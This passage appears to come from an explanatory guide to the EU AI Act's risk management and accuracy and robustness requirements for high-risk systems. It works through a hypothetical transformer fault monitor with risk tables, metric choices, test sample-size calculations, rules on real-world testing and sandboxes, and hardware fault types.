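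Switching on a transformer causes a surge of current. Suppose the monitor's neural network mistakes this surge for a dangerous fault. The firm could train the network on more recordings of such surges, which would reduce the risk by design. It could also add a control that opens the breakers only if a second sensor confirms the fault. Or it could tell operators to turn the monitor off before they switch on a transformer. That would be cheapest, but someone would eventually forget to turn it back on.

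The provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. Under paragraph 4, it must also consider how its measures affect one another. For example, a second sensor reduces false disconnections, but if it breaks, the monitor may fail to act on a real fault.

### What the draft standard adds

The European standards committee JTC 21 has drafted a standard for this process, prEN 18228, which appeared in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity. In the German standards body's catalogue, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the public comment period in Germany as 11 September to 11 November 2026.

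The draft sets out a more detailed procedure for meeting Article 9. The provider writes a risk management plan and keeps a file of the results. It sets objective criteria for accepting each residual risk and the overall residual risk, and its management is responsible for the policy behind those criteria. The provider then analyses and evaluates the risks, tests the system, applies controls, verifies them and evaluates the remaining risk. According to VDE's summary, the provider applies controls in a fixed order, starting with safe design, then protective measures, then information and training, and may not market a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable.

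Under the draft's definitions, damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The loss of an expensive transformer is therefore not enough by itself, but the fire and the blackout count if they endanger people. The draft also defines the *state of the art*, which the provider must take into account, as generally accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. The monitor's maker should therefore use established ways of detecting memory errors but could ignore a method that exists only in newly published papers. Teichmann is stricter and expects providers to compare their solutions constantly with the cutting edge.

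The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) points out that the draft also explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people. That should help providers with paragraph 9. But the draft doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable, for vulnerable people or anyone else.

Many companies already manage their risks under ISO 31000, an international standard for organisations of every kind. Its steps resemble those in Article 9, but it defines risk by the effect on the organisation's own objectives. CEN-CENELEC state that their draft is not intended for risks faced by organisations. Suppose the ranking program tends to reject qualified older applicants. Under ISO 31000, its provider might record the risk of a €200,000 lawsuit, insure against it and take no further action. Insurance doesn't protect the applicants, so the risk under Article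 9 would be unchanged.

There is evidence that companies tend to think this way. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, focusing on systems used in five member states. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks. Nobody working on employment systems mentioned the right to engage in work, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. The sample was small. The interviews also took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the rules were due to apply, so practice may have improved since.

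### Using an existing risk process

Under paragraph 10, providers that already have to run a risk management process under another EU law can build the requirements of paragraphs 1 to 9 into that process. The manufacturer of the software that marks tumours, for example, will normally have a process based on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes its definition of a risk management file from the same standard, so the manufacturer should be able to use much of the same paperwork for both.

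According to VDE, the main addition is that the manufacturer must assess possible violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination or invasion of patients' privacy, and decide when it would accept such a risk.

A company that follows ISO 31000 voluntarily cannot rely on Article 9(10), because no EU law requires its process. The company can still extend that process to satisfy Article 9, as long as it considers harm to other people as well as to itself.

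### What counts as acceptable

Paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this or how much risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, but an authority or a court may disagree later, often after an accident has made the risk look more obvious than it did at the time. The provider therefore needs a record of its reasons.

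Pouget and Zuhdi reported in 2024 that the people writing the standards did not want to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. The consumer organisation ANEC and the campaign group EDRi also wanted such decisions to stay within the democratic process. The 2026 draft leaves each provider to set its own limits. Two firms selling similar ranking programs could therefore tolerate very different gaps between men's and women's scores and both follow the standard.

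Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the European Commission to fill this gap. It could, for instance, call for further investigation when job evaluation scores consistently differ by 20% between protected groups, and set a much lower threshold for systems that control access to medical care. FRA concluded that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise in fundamental rights.

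How much a provider must spend to reduce a risk is also disputed. The Commission's original proposal required reduction "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered this unworkable, especially if authorities interpreted it narrowly. They preferred Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits. The final text is a compromise. Providers need to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but paragraph 5 still calls for design measures "in as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost.

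Teichmann interprets paragraph 5 using the safety engineering principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, the provider must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a second pressure sensor on every monitor would cost €300,000 in total and prevent harm that the firm values at €200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the firm leave the sensor out. Under ALARP, the firm would probably have to fit it, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. If "technically feasible" is read literally, the firm would have to fit the sensor even if it cost €30 million.

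The literal interpretation is hard to apply because some further improvement is nearly always feasible. It is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, which covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate, and with the "appropriate balance" that paragraph 4 requires. An ordinary cost-benefit test is too lenient, since the key phrase in paragraph 5 is about feasibility. ALARP falls between the two and is probably the most sensible test for providers until a court decides.

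Medical device manufacturers already have to show that a device's benefits justify its residual risk. Ebers's *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the AI Act for lacking such a risk-benefit analysis (CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research). The omission matters for a product like the monitor, which will miss some faults but catch many that the relays would not.

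### Whether rights can be weighed like injuries

All these tests depend on the provider being able to rate how severe a harm is, which is much harder for violations of rights than for injuries. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights, and Pouget and Zuhdi note that courts usually decide how serious a violation is, and that their decisions vary between member states. An engineer can rank a burn below a death, but there is no accepted scale for deciding whether an unfair rejection for a job is worse than a loss of privacy.

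Some violations are also unlawful however rare. If the ranking program rejected women because they were women, its provider could not defend itself by showing that this happened to only one applicant in a thousand, or that fixing it would cost too much. Teichmann, who otherwise favours ALARP, accepts that residual bias that systematically discriminates would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. Smuha and Yeung warn in *The European Union's AI Act* that the law as a whole may protect fundamental rights far less than it promises.

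Scores can help a provider decide which problems to tackle first, but they are a poor basis for deciding that a remaining violation of a right is acceptable. Courts also balance most rights against other interests, which is a fair argument for a common method. But a court asks whether a particular interference is necessary and proportionate, given the reasons for it, and a provider cannot answer that with a score of "moderate, unlikely". CEN-CENELEC's draft treats fundamental rights in a separate annex, which covers the criteria for accepting interferences with them.

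### A risk table for the transformer monitor

The monitor mainly poses risks to health and safety, so the ordinary method suits it better. The table uses Pouget and Zuhdi's levels, but the scores are invented for illustration. In this example, the firm will accept a risk of significant harm only if the harm is unlikely and any further measure would be grossly disproportionate.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood before measures | Measures | Residual risk |
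|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fault: the tank bursts and burns | Significant | Possible | Train on more recordings of rare faults; keep the relays independent of the monitor | Significant, unlikely: acceptable |
| False disconnection: a town loses power | Significant | Possible | Train on more harmless disturbances; require a second sensor to confirm a fault | Significant, unlikely: acceptable |
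| Sensor drift: a real fault looks normal | Significant | Possible | Compare the sensors and raise an alarm if they diverge; calibrate them every year | Significant, unlikely: acceptable |
| Operator over-reliance: staff neglect relays and inspections | Significant | Possible | Warn in the instructions; train staff | Significant, possible: not acceptable |
| Hardware failure: a chip fault stops or corrupts the calculation | Significant | Possible (assumed, no data) | Use error-correcting memory; restart the chip automatically if it stalls | Significant, possible until evidence supports a lower score: not acceptable |

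Severity is the same in every row because someone could die in each case. Everything therefore depends on the likelihoods.

The firm can't sell the monitor yet. It used only warnings and training to address over-reliance, and people who trust a machine tend to ignore both. A design change would do more. The monitor could check the relays' status automatically and alert the control centre if someone had disabled one or let its inspection lapse. The firm would then score the risk again. It also needs evidence of how often the chip fails and what the monitor does when that happens.

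The likelihoods refer to people being harmed, not to the network making a mistake. Suppose a transformer develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years on average, the relays miss one such fault in ten, the monitor misses one in 20 of those, and one in ten of the resulting accidents injures someone. The yearly probability of an injury at one transformer is then

1/50 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

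If the firm sells 1,000 monitors and each runs for 20 years, it should expect 0.2 such accidents in total, or about a one-in-five chance of at least one, even though the risk looks remote for a single monitor. The firm should state whether "unlikely" refers to one monitor or to all of them. The same figures would give four accidents without the monitors, and Ebers would want the law to take this kind of reduction into account.

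Each number in the calculation needs its own evidence. Grid companies' records can show how often transformers fail, and tests can show how often the monitor misses a fault. But the firm must measure the monitor's "one in 20" miss rate on faults that the relays miss. If it uses the average rate for all faults, including those that are easy to detect, it will probably underestimate the danger.

### Mistakes in the scoring

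Suppose the firm has run 50 monitors for a year without a chip failure. CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as data, which the provider can obtain through observation, measurement, testing or other means. The firm's record is data, but it doesn't support scoring a chip failure as "unlikely". The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, puts the upper limit of the failure rate at about three divided by the number of trials, with 95% confidence. The true rate could therefore still be as high as 6% per monitor per year, which would mean an average of more than one failure per monitor over 20 years.

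Providers can also overestimate how much human oversight reduces risk. FRA found that its interviewees relied heavily on human oversight, and cautions that its effectiveness depends partly on whether providers and deployers account for automation bias. An operator cannot prevent the monitor from disconnecting a healthy transformer, because the monitor acts without waiting for anyone. The operator can only restore the power afterwards, which shortens the blackout and may reduce the harm, but doesn't make a false disconnection less likely.

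Finally, a provider may check each row but forget to assess the overall residual risk. The risks in the monitor's table are not independent. In a heatwave, heavy demand for electricity could strain the transformer while the heat pushed the sensors out of calibration and made the chip less reliable. The monitor would then be most likely to fail when it was most likely to be needed. The firm has to assess that combination too, even if it has found each risk acceptable on its own.

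## Testing accuracy and robustness before release

Several numbers in the transformer monitor's risk assessment can only come from tests, most importantly the share of dangerous faults that the monitor misses. Article 9(6) to (8) governs these tests, which the provider must use to find the most suitable risk management measures. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with Articles 8 to 15. So besides testing the neural network's accuracy, the provider has to check, for example, that the monitor logs every disconnection and that an operator can switch it off.

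The provider must test the system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, and during development as appropriate. It must judge the results against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of faults the system misses. A probabilistic threshold is a pass mark expressed as a probability, such as a miss rate below 0.1%.

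A firm has to choose the pass mark before it sees the test results, because otherwise it could pick whichever metric made its product look best. The monitor's trip setting, the score at which the network treats the readings as a dangerous fault, is a separate threshold. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), accepts that developers may settle on some threshold values while they optimise a model, in a robustness guide that grew out of a pilot project with companies.

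*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these rules into questions for providers of recruitment tools based on large language models. The questions cover which alternative metrics the provider considered, whether experiments informed its choice, what the chosen metrics don't measure, and what evidence it has that it tested the system before release. A provider could answer most of them with a dated test plan written before the final test.

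Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical pass mark (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, found that the law leaves important choices about reference answers, metrics and acceptance levels to providers and deploying bodies. The Act also requires consistent performance but does not specify a statistic for how far repeated runs must agree. If the applicant-ranking program used a language model, it might rank the same CV differently on two occasions. Its provider could run each CV 20 times and limit how often the ranking may change, but would have to choose that limit itself.

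### Choosing the metric

The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than everyday machine learning, where it means the percentage of correct answers. The Commission's request for standards defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) cite this definition in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* and argue that a provider makes a judgement about which errors matter most whenever it selects, combines or measures metrics or sets a pass mark.

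The main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs. Melanoma is rare, so a program that labels everyone healthy can be almost 100% accurate. Suppose 20 people in a test group of 10,000 have melanoma. The table compares that program, which would find none of them, with one that finds 18 but also flags 500 healthy people.

| Metric | What it measures | Always "healthy" | Finds 18, flags 500 healthy people |
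|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers among all answers | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall | Melanomas found among all melanomas | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | Real melanomas among all flagged cases | No cases flagged | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates for ill and healthy people | 50% | 92.5% |

The useless program scores best on accuracy. Measuring recall would reveal the problem, but a program could reach 100% recall by flagging everyone, so the provider also needs a metric for false alarms.

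A provider could also give more weight to a missed melanoma than to a false alarm, but in this example the useless program would still score better unless a missed melanoma counted at least 28 times as much. Someone has to choose that number, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that many people would object to weighing a patient's death against a clinic's workload at all.

Combined scores can hide how the developer weighed one type of error against another. The F1 score merges precision and recall into one figure. A variant lets the developer favour one over the other, but the effect of this weighting is hard to predict or to reconstruct afterwards. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its metrics in the technical documentation. It doesn't expressly require separate figures for each type of error, though these would let an inspector see how many errors of one type the provider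 accepted to reduce the other.

The transformer monitor has a more extreme version of the same problem. If it classifies readings ten times a second, it makes about 315 million classifications a year, while a dangerous fault occurs on average once in 50 years. With 99.9% accuracy per reading, it could still be wrong about 315,000 times a year. A monitor that never disconnected anything would be almost perfectly accurate, even though it would miss every dangerous fault. The firm should instead measure the share of dangerous faults missed and the number of false disconnections per transformer per year.

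Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. If a system detects transformer faults, a grid company would learn very little from "99.9% accurate". A useful statement would give the rates of missed faults and false alarms, the kinds of transformer and fault in the test, and the statistical uncertainty.

### Test data and results for subgroups

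Developers normally divide their data into training data to teach the model, validation data to adjust it, and test data for an independent final check. The final check is no longer independent if they keep adjusting the model until it passes.

Article 10 requires the training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting where customers will use the system. Recordings from Spanish substations may be a poor guide to how the monitor will perform in a Finnish winter. For systems that don't involve training a model, paragraph 6 applies these criteria only to the test data, so a provider of hand-written decision rules still needs a representative test set.

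Similar cases must not be split between the training and test sets. If a melanoma data set contains several photographs of each patient, the program may recognise a patient from the training data. Dividing the data by patient gives a better estimate of how the program will perform on new patients. The monitor's maker should likewise keep all recordings from any one transformer in the same set.

Developers often use *stratified sampling* to make a test set representative. It preserves the proportions of chosen characteristics, but this becomes difficult when there are many. A set can contain the right shares of women and older people but hardly any older women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination against such combined groups can then go unnoticed.

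Accuracy estimates for small groups are also less certain. Suppose the applicant-ranking program correctly handles 1,800 of 2,000 test applicants, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 91%. If 40 of those applicants are women over 55 and the program handles 36 of them correctly, its accuracy for that group is also 90%, but the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The provider can't conclude that the program treats older women as well as everyone else. Annex IV requires the provider to document accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends the system to be used, so collecting more test cases from small groups would help.

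Developers often estimate such intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the original one and measuring how much the score varies. This shows how much the score depends on which examples were selected by chance, but it can't show how the program treats people who are missing from the data.

Testing for discrimination may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health, which data protection law normally restricts. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which the Omnibus moved into a new Article 4a and extended to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A provider may use sensitive data only if it can't detect or correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the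 bias. Sex and age are not in this protected category, so the provider can compare results for men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

Even a representative test set needs correct answers to compare with the system's output. Doctors can usually confirm a melanoma by examining tissue, but there is no comparable way to confirm which job applicant is best. If the provider uses recruiters' past decisions as the correct answers, a high score may only mean that the system has learned the recruiters' prejudices.

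### Setting the pass mark

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the accuracy a system needs depends more on its role than on how well people do the same task. If a hospital replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients with software, the software should be more accurate than the dermatologists. If the software only gives family doctors an additional opinion on other patients, lower accuracy may be enough. When nobody has performed the task before, the provider cannot compare the system with people and must start from the harm it could cause.

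The monitor belongs largely in this last group, because it is meant to catch faults that the relays miss. Its maker can start from the risk assessment, where it assumed that the monitor would miss no more than one in 20 of those faults. If the maker tests against a laxer figure, the test will not support its conclusion that the residual risk is acceptable.

The provider must also decide how to treat uncertainty. If the test was small, a system with a measured miss rate of 4% could have a true rate above a 5% limit. It is safer to require the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit, and this is hard to avoid when errors could cause serious harm. The provider should also decide in advance whether every subgroup must meet the limit or only the average.

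### Changed and noisy inputs

A system can do well on its test set but fail when conditions change slightly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies, covered by Article 15(4), from deliberate attacks, covered by Article 15(5). In machine learning research, accidental problems include random noise in the data and *distribution shift*, where the data in use differs from the training data. For example, a hospital's new X-ray machine may produce images that differ from those used to train the software. Article 15(4) also covers faults inside the system, such as a defective chip, which need separate tests.

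AESIA illustrates a test for small changes with software that helps police identify false crime reports. A few words should not decide the result, and wrongly labelling a true report as false is especially serious because the police may then fail to investigate it. The test has these steps:

1. Select equal numbers of true and false reports from the test data.
2. Prepare a broad list of Spanish words.
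3. Create new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Compare the software's results for the new versions with its results for the originals.

The test changes ten words in a 200-word report. The provider can then count how many reports switch category, and should count switches from true to false separately because they do more harm. AESIA doesn't say how many switches are acceptable.

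The test needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but it has limits. Random changes can produce nonsense, or alter a report's meaning so much that a different result is correct. They also differ from the variation police will see, such as spelling mistakes, dialect and clumsy translation. Stable results can also be wrong. Software that labelled every report true would pass because its results would never switch, so the provider has to measure accuracy on the changed reports as well.

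This tests *local* robustness, because it examines small changes around particular examples. *Global* robustness, a guarantee for every input within a defined range, is much harder to establish, especially for text or images, where that range is difficult to define. AESIA recommends checking both as far as the state of the art for the type of model allows.

For the monitor, the firm could add electrical noise to recorded faults, shift the temperature readings by a few degrees or remove one sensor's data. It should base the size of these changes on how real sensors behave. AESIA describes a staff promotion system that handles missing data by alerting staff to employees with incomplete records and producing a second ranking with estimates for the missing information. A monitor that acts within a fraction of a second can't wait for someone to complete the data, so the firm has to decide beforehand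 what the monitor should do when a sensor's data is missing.

AESIA also advises providers to test on hardware with the same memory, speed and numerical precision as the hardware customers will use. If the firm developed the network on a powerful server and then compressed it to fit the substation chip, test results from the server may not apply to the compressed version.

### Drift and feedback loops

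Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, so a provider also has to consider changes after release. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs. For instance, new solar farms might alter the normal pattern of current through a transformer. What AESIA calls *model drift* is a change in what the same inputs mean. A pressure reading that is harmless in a new transformer might signal danger in an old one.

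A provider cannot test for every future change before release, but it can test for likely ones. The monitor's maker could train the network on recordings up to 2024 and test it on those from 2025 and 2026, or leave one type of transformer out of the training data and test the network on that type. A large drop in performance would suggest that the maker should limit the monitor's intended purpose or plan to retrain the network often.

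After release, the correct answers needed to measure a model's performance may take a long time to arrive. AESIA mentions methods that use the model's own confidence to estimate its performance until then. These methods can work when only the inputs change, but they are unreliable when the correct answers for the same inputs change, because the model may be confident in answers that are now wrong.

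Feedback loops occur when a system's output influences the data it later learns from. If the ranking program learns only from the careers of people whom employers hired, it gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed. An early bias against one group can then persist or grow. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. AESIA's advice also covers systems that the provider retrains periodically, because feedback loops can develop in them too, though more slowly.

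In AESIA's example, police officers correct the software when it misjudges a report, and the provider uses these corrections in later training. A feedback loop can easily persist despite these corrections, because if officers stop investigating reports that the software labels false, they won't discover its worst errors. The provider could ask the police to investigate a random sample of reports regardless of label, and could simulate several rounds of retraining before release to see whether errors accumulate.

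### The standard that providers are waiting for

A harmonised standard could set out how providers should do much of this work, but the relevant ones are at an early stage. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was about to go to the Commission before its public consultation. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and had no entry for accuracy or robustness.

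Accuracy and robustness now have separate projects, prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. The new drafts can presumably build on the earlier text, but that date is only 16 months before the deadline for Annex III systems. AESIA's guide gives the old number, prEN 18229-2, for the future standard on accuracy and robustness. DIN also still lists prEN 18229-2 under that title, but with a summary about transparency. A provider that orders it for help with accuracy may get the wrong document.

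Little else about the accuracy standard is public. According to the abstract on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify how many faults a transformer monitor may miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave the difficult judgements to providers.

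In the meantime, providers can use test methods from international standards, though these standards give no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts and cites them. For example, a draft third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers statistical methods, which let providers test a wide range of inputs.

### Whether the legal test is too vague

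Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 is vague, which makes it hard to tell engineers what the law requires. The Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle", or explain whether robustness means more than keeping accuracy stable. The requirements also apply to whole systems, while most research tests only models. A fault monitor with an excellent neural network may still be dangerous if its sensors are poor, and a second sensor that confirms each fault may make up for a fragile network.

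The EU's Cybersecurity Act covers both accidents and attacks, but the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A provider could wrongly assume that a certificate covering accidental failures also shows that the system meets the robustness requirements.

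The required level of robustness is also unclear. Article 15(1) calls for an "appropriate" level, which suggests that a provider may stop improving a system once it is good enough. But Article 15(4) calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which suggests that the provider must keep improving it while it can. Read literally, that phrase raises the same difficulty as "technically feasible" in Article 9(5).

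One answer is to read the two paragraphs together and apply the ALARP test here too, using the state of the art under Article 8 to judge what is possible. A court could still prefer a stricter reading.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues defend the open wording of the accuracy requirement because the law covers uses as different as cancer detection and university admissions, and no single threshold could suit them all. This argument is convincing against putting a number in the Act itself, but weaker against setting numbers for particular uses, which the Commission or a standards committee could do.

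Providers can also make their own interpretation explicit. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which proposes automatic compliance checks for generative AI, calculates the required pass rate in a robustness test as

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated loss).

The claimed rate comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, later, a harmonised standard. Suppose the provider of the police software claims that 97% of reports keep their category when a few words change, tolerates a loss of three points and accepts a floor of 90%. The software must achieve 94%. If the provider had claimed only 92%, the formula would require 90%, so a lower claim makes the test easier. Only the floor protects against this, and nobody has yet published a suitable one for most high-risk uses. The method lets an inspector see the provider's judgement and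 challenge it more easily, but it can't show that the judgement is right.

### How many faults the monitor must catch

Suppose the monitor's maker wants to state in the instructions that the monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of all dangerous faults, with 95% confidence. It plans to test the monitor on recorded faults and to accept no misses. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability that the monitor catches all *n* of them is

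(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The firm wants this probability to be at most 5% if the true miss rate is 0.1%, because a monitor that bad should rarely pass. It therefore needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The firm must test the monitor on 2,995 faults without a miss. The rule of three from the risk assessment gives almost the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.001 is 3,000. The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that this monitor is good enough.

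A less ambitious claim needs far fewer cases:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no miss |
|---|---|
| 5% (one in 20) | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the firm wants to allow one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a miss rate of 0.1%, this takes about 4,740 faults. The larger test is less likely to fail a good monitor. A monitor with a true miss rate of one in 10,000 would have a 92% chance of passing it, compared with 74% for the test that allows no misses.

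The firm must choose between the tests in advance. Suppose it begins with 2,995 faults, sees one miss and then continues to 4,740, hoping to see no more. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.1% would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. This is a practical reason for the rule in Article 9(8) that thresholds be set before testing.

Real faults are too rare to supply a test of this size. If each transformer has one dangerous fault every 50 years, collecting 2,995 faults would take about 150,000 transformer-years, or 150 years of monitoring 1,000 transformers. The firm will be tempted to reach that number with simulations or variations of the recordings it has.

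Repeated cases add much less evidence than their number suggests. If the firm replays one recording 100 times through a network that always gives the same answer to the same input, it learns nothing after the first run. Adding noise helps a little, but a network that recognises the original will probably recognise most of the variants. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

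where *m* is the number of variants per original and *r* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the firm makes 100 variants of each of 30 real faults, and *r* is 0.5. Its 3,000 cases are then worth roughly 59 independent ones. That would be enough to rule out a miss rate of 5%, but nowhere near enough for 0.1%.

Simulations can provide more varied cases, but the calculation accounts only for chance. If the simulator represents an electric arc incorrectly, all 3,000 cases may contain the same error, and adding more simulated cases won't reveal it. The firm should compare the simulator with real recordings that it didn't use to build the simulator, and report simulated and real results separately.

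To show that the system meets the one-in-20 limit from the risk assessment, the firm needs to test it on only 59 faults, provided it catches them all, but they must be faults that the relays miss. Since the relays miss one dangerous fault in ten, the firm would need records covering about 29,500 transformer-years. A single grid company might not have enough records, but several large ones together could, provided their sensors recorded the right data. If the firm can't get these records, it should declare a weaker figure and reconsider whether the residual risk is acceptable.

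### Testing in real conditions

Under Article 9(7), a provider may also test its system in the real world before release. Article 60 sets the conditions for doing so outside a regulatory sandbox. The provider must write a test plan, submit it to the market surveillance authority, and register the test. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law requires an express decision. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.

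Participants must give informed consent beforehand. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them about the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience, their right to refuse or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can also ask the provider to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then not harm participants.

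Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The provider must report serious incidents and remains liable for any damage. In a test of the ranking program, each applicant must agree to take part, and a recruiter must be able to ignore the ranking. Applicants may fear that refusing will keep them from getting the job, so the employer should assure them that it won't.

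The monitor is harder to fit into these rules because nobody can undo a blackout, and it's unclear whether the town's residents would count as participants whose consent the firm needs. The firm can avoid most of these problems by keeping the monitor disconnected from the breakers and having it record what it would have done.

Such a test would reveal little about missed faults, because the firm could expect only two dangerous faults among 100 transformers over the maximum of 12 months. It would reveal more about false disconnections. If the monitor never wrongly tried to disconnect a transformer during the test, the upper limit under the rule of three would be about three false disconnections per 100 transformers per year.

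Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Union's Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as the software that marks tumours. Other rules on testing these products still apply, so the software's manufacturer must also follow medical device law on clinical studies.

For products under Section B, such as cars and machinery, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world testing under the AI Act. The maker of the camera that stops a robot arm could therefore have this option in one country but not in another. A state that allows testing must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before applying it, and require a test plan that the provider and the authority agree on. Most of Article 60's safeguards also apply, including consent and oversight. Article 60a does not list the condition that people can reverse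 or disregard the output, perhaps because nobody can reverse an emergency stop. Each framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a provider develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The provider and the authority agree on a plan beforehand, which can include testing in real conditions. The Omnibus gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one national sandbox in operation. It also allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. The monitor would not qualify for the EU-level sandbox, because national authorities normally supervise critical infrastructure systems.

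If a sandbox project includes a real-world test, the test plan is now part of the sandbox plan. A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act for infringements during the project, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

At the end, the authority writes a report on the results, which the provider can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the report into account positively, but it is not a certificate. The main benefit for the monitor's maker may be that, before spending years collecting recordings, it can ask the authority whether 59 real faults and a well-checked simulator would be enough.

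## Measuring how hardware faults affect an AI system

The accuracy and robustness tests in the previous section assume that the chip does its arithmetic correctly. Chips sometimes don't, and the firm behind the transformer monitor has no data on how often its chip will fail or how the monitor will behave when it does. Field records and radiation tests can show how often faults cause errors. *Fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing faults into hardware, a simulation or software, shows how those faults affect the output.

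Most recent research concerns GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run most large AI models. The firm can use the same methods, but it shouldn't assume the numbers apply to a small chip in a substation.

### Transient and permanent faults

A *transient fault* briefly disturbs the chip but does no lasting damage. For example, a neutron from cosmic radiation can flip a stored 0 to a 1. The value stays wrong until the program overwrites it.

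A *permanent fault* is a physical defect. In the simplest case, a wire or memory cell is stuck at 0 or 1, regardless of what the chip writes to it. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace permanent faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and the gradual wear of transistors and wiring with age.

Some defects, called *intermittent* faults, cause errors only occasionally. For example, a worn transistor may switch slightly too slowly, so the chip produces errors only when it is hot or its supply voltage drops. These faults are hard to find because the chip may pass every test in a cool room and later fail in hot weather.

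### Silent data corruption and FIT

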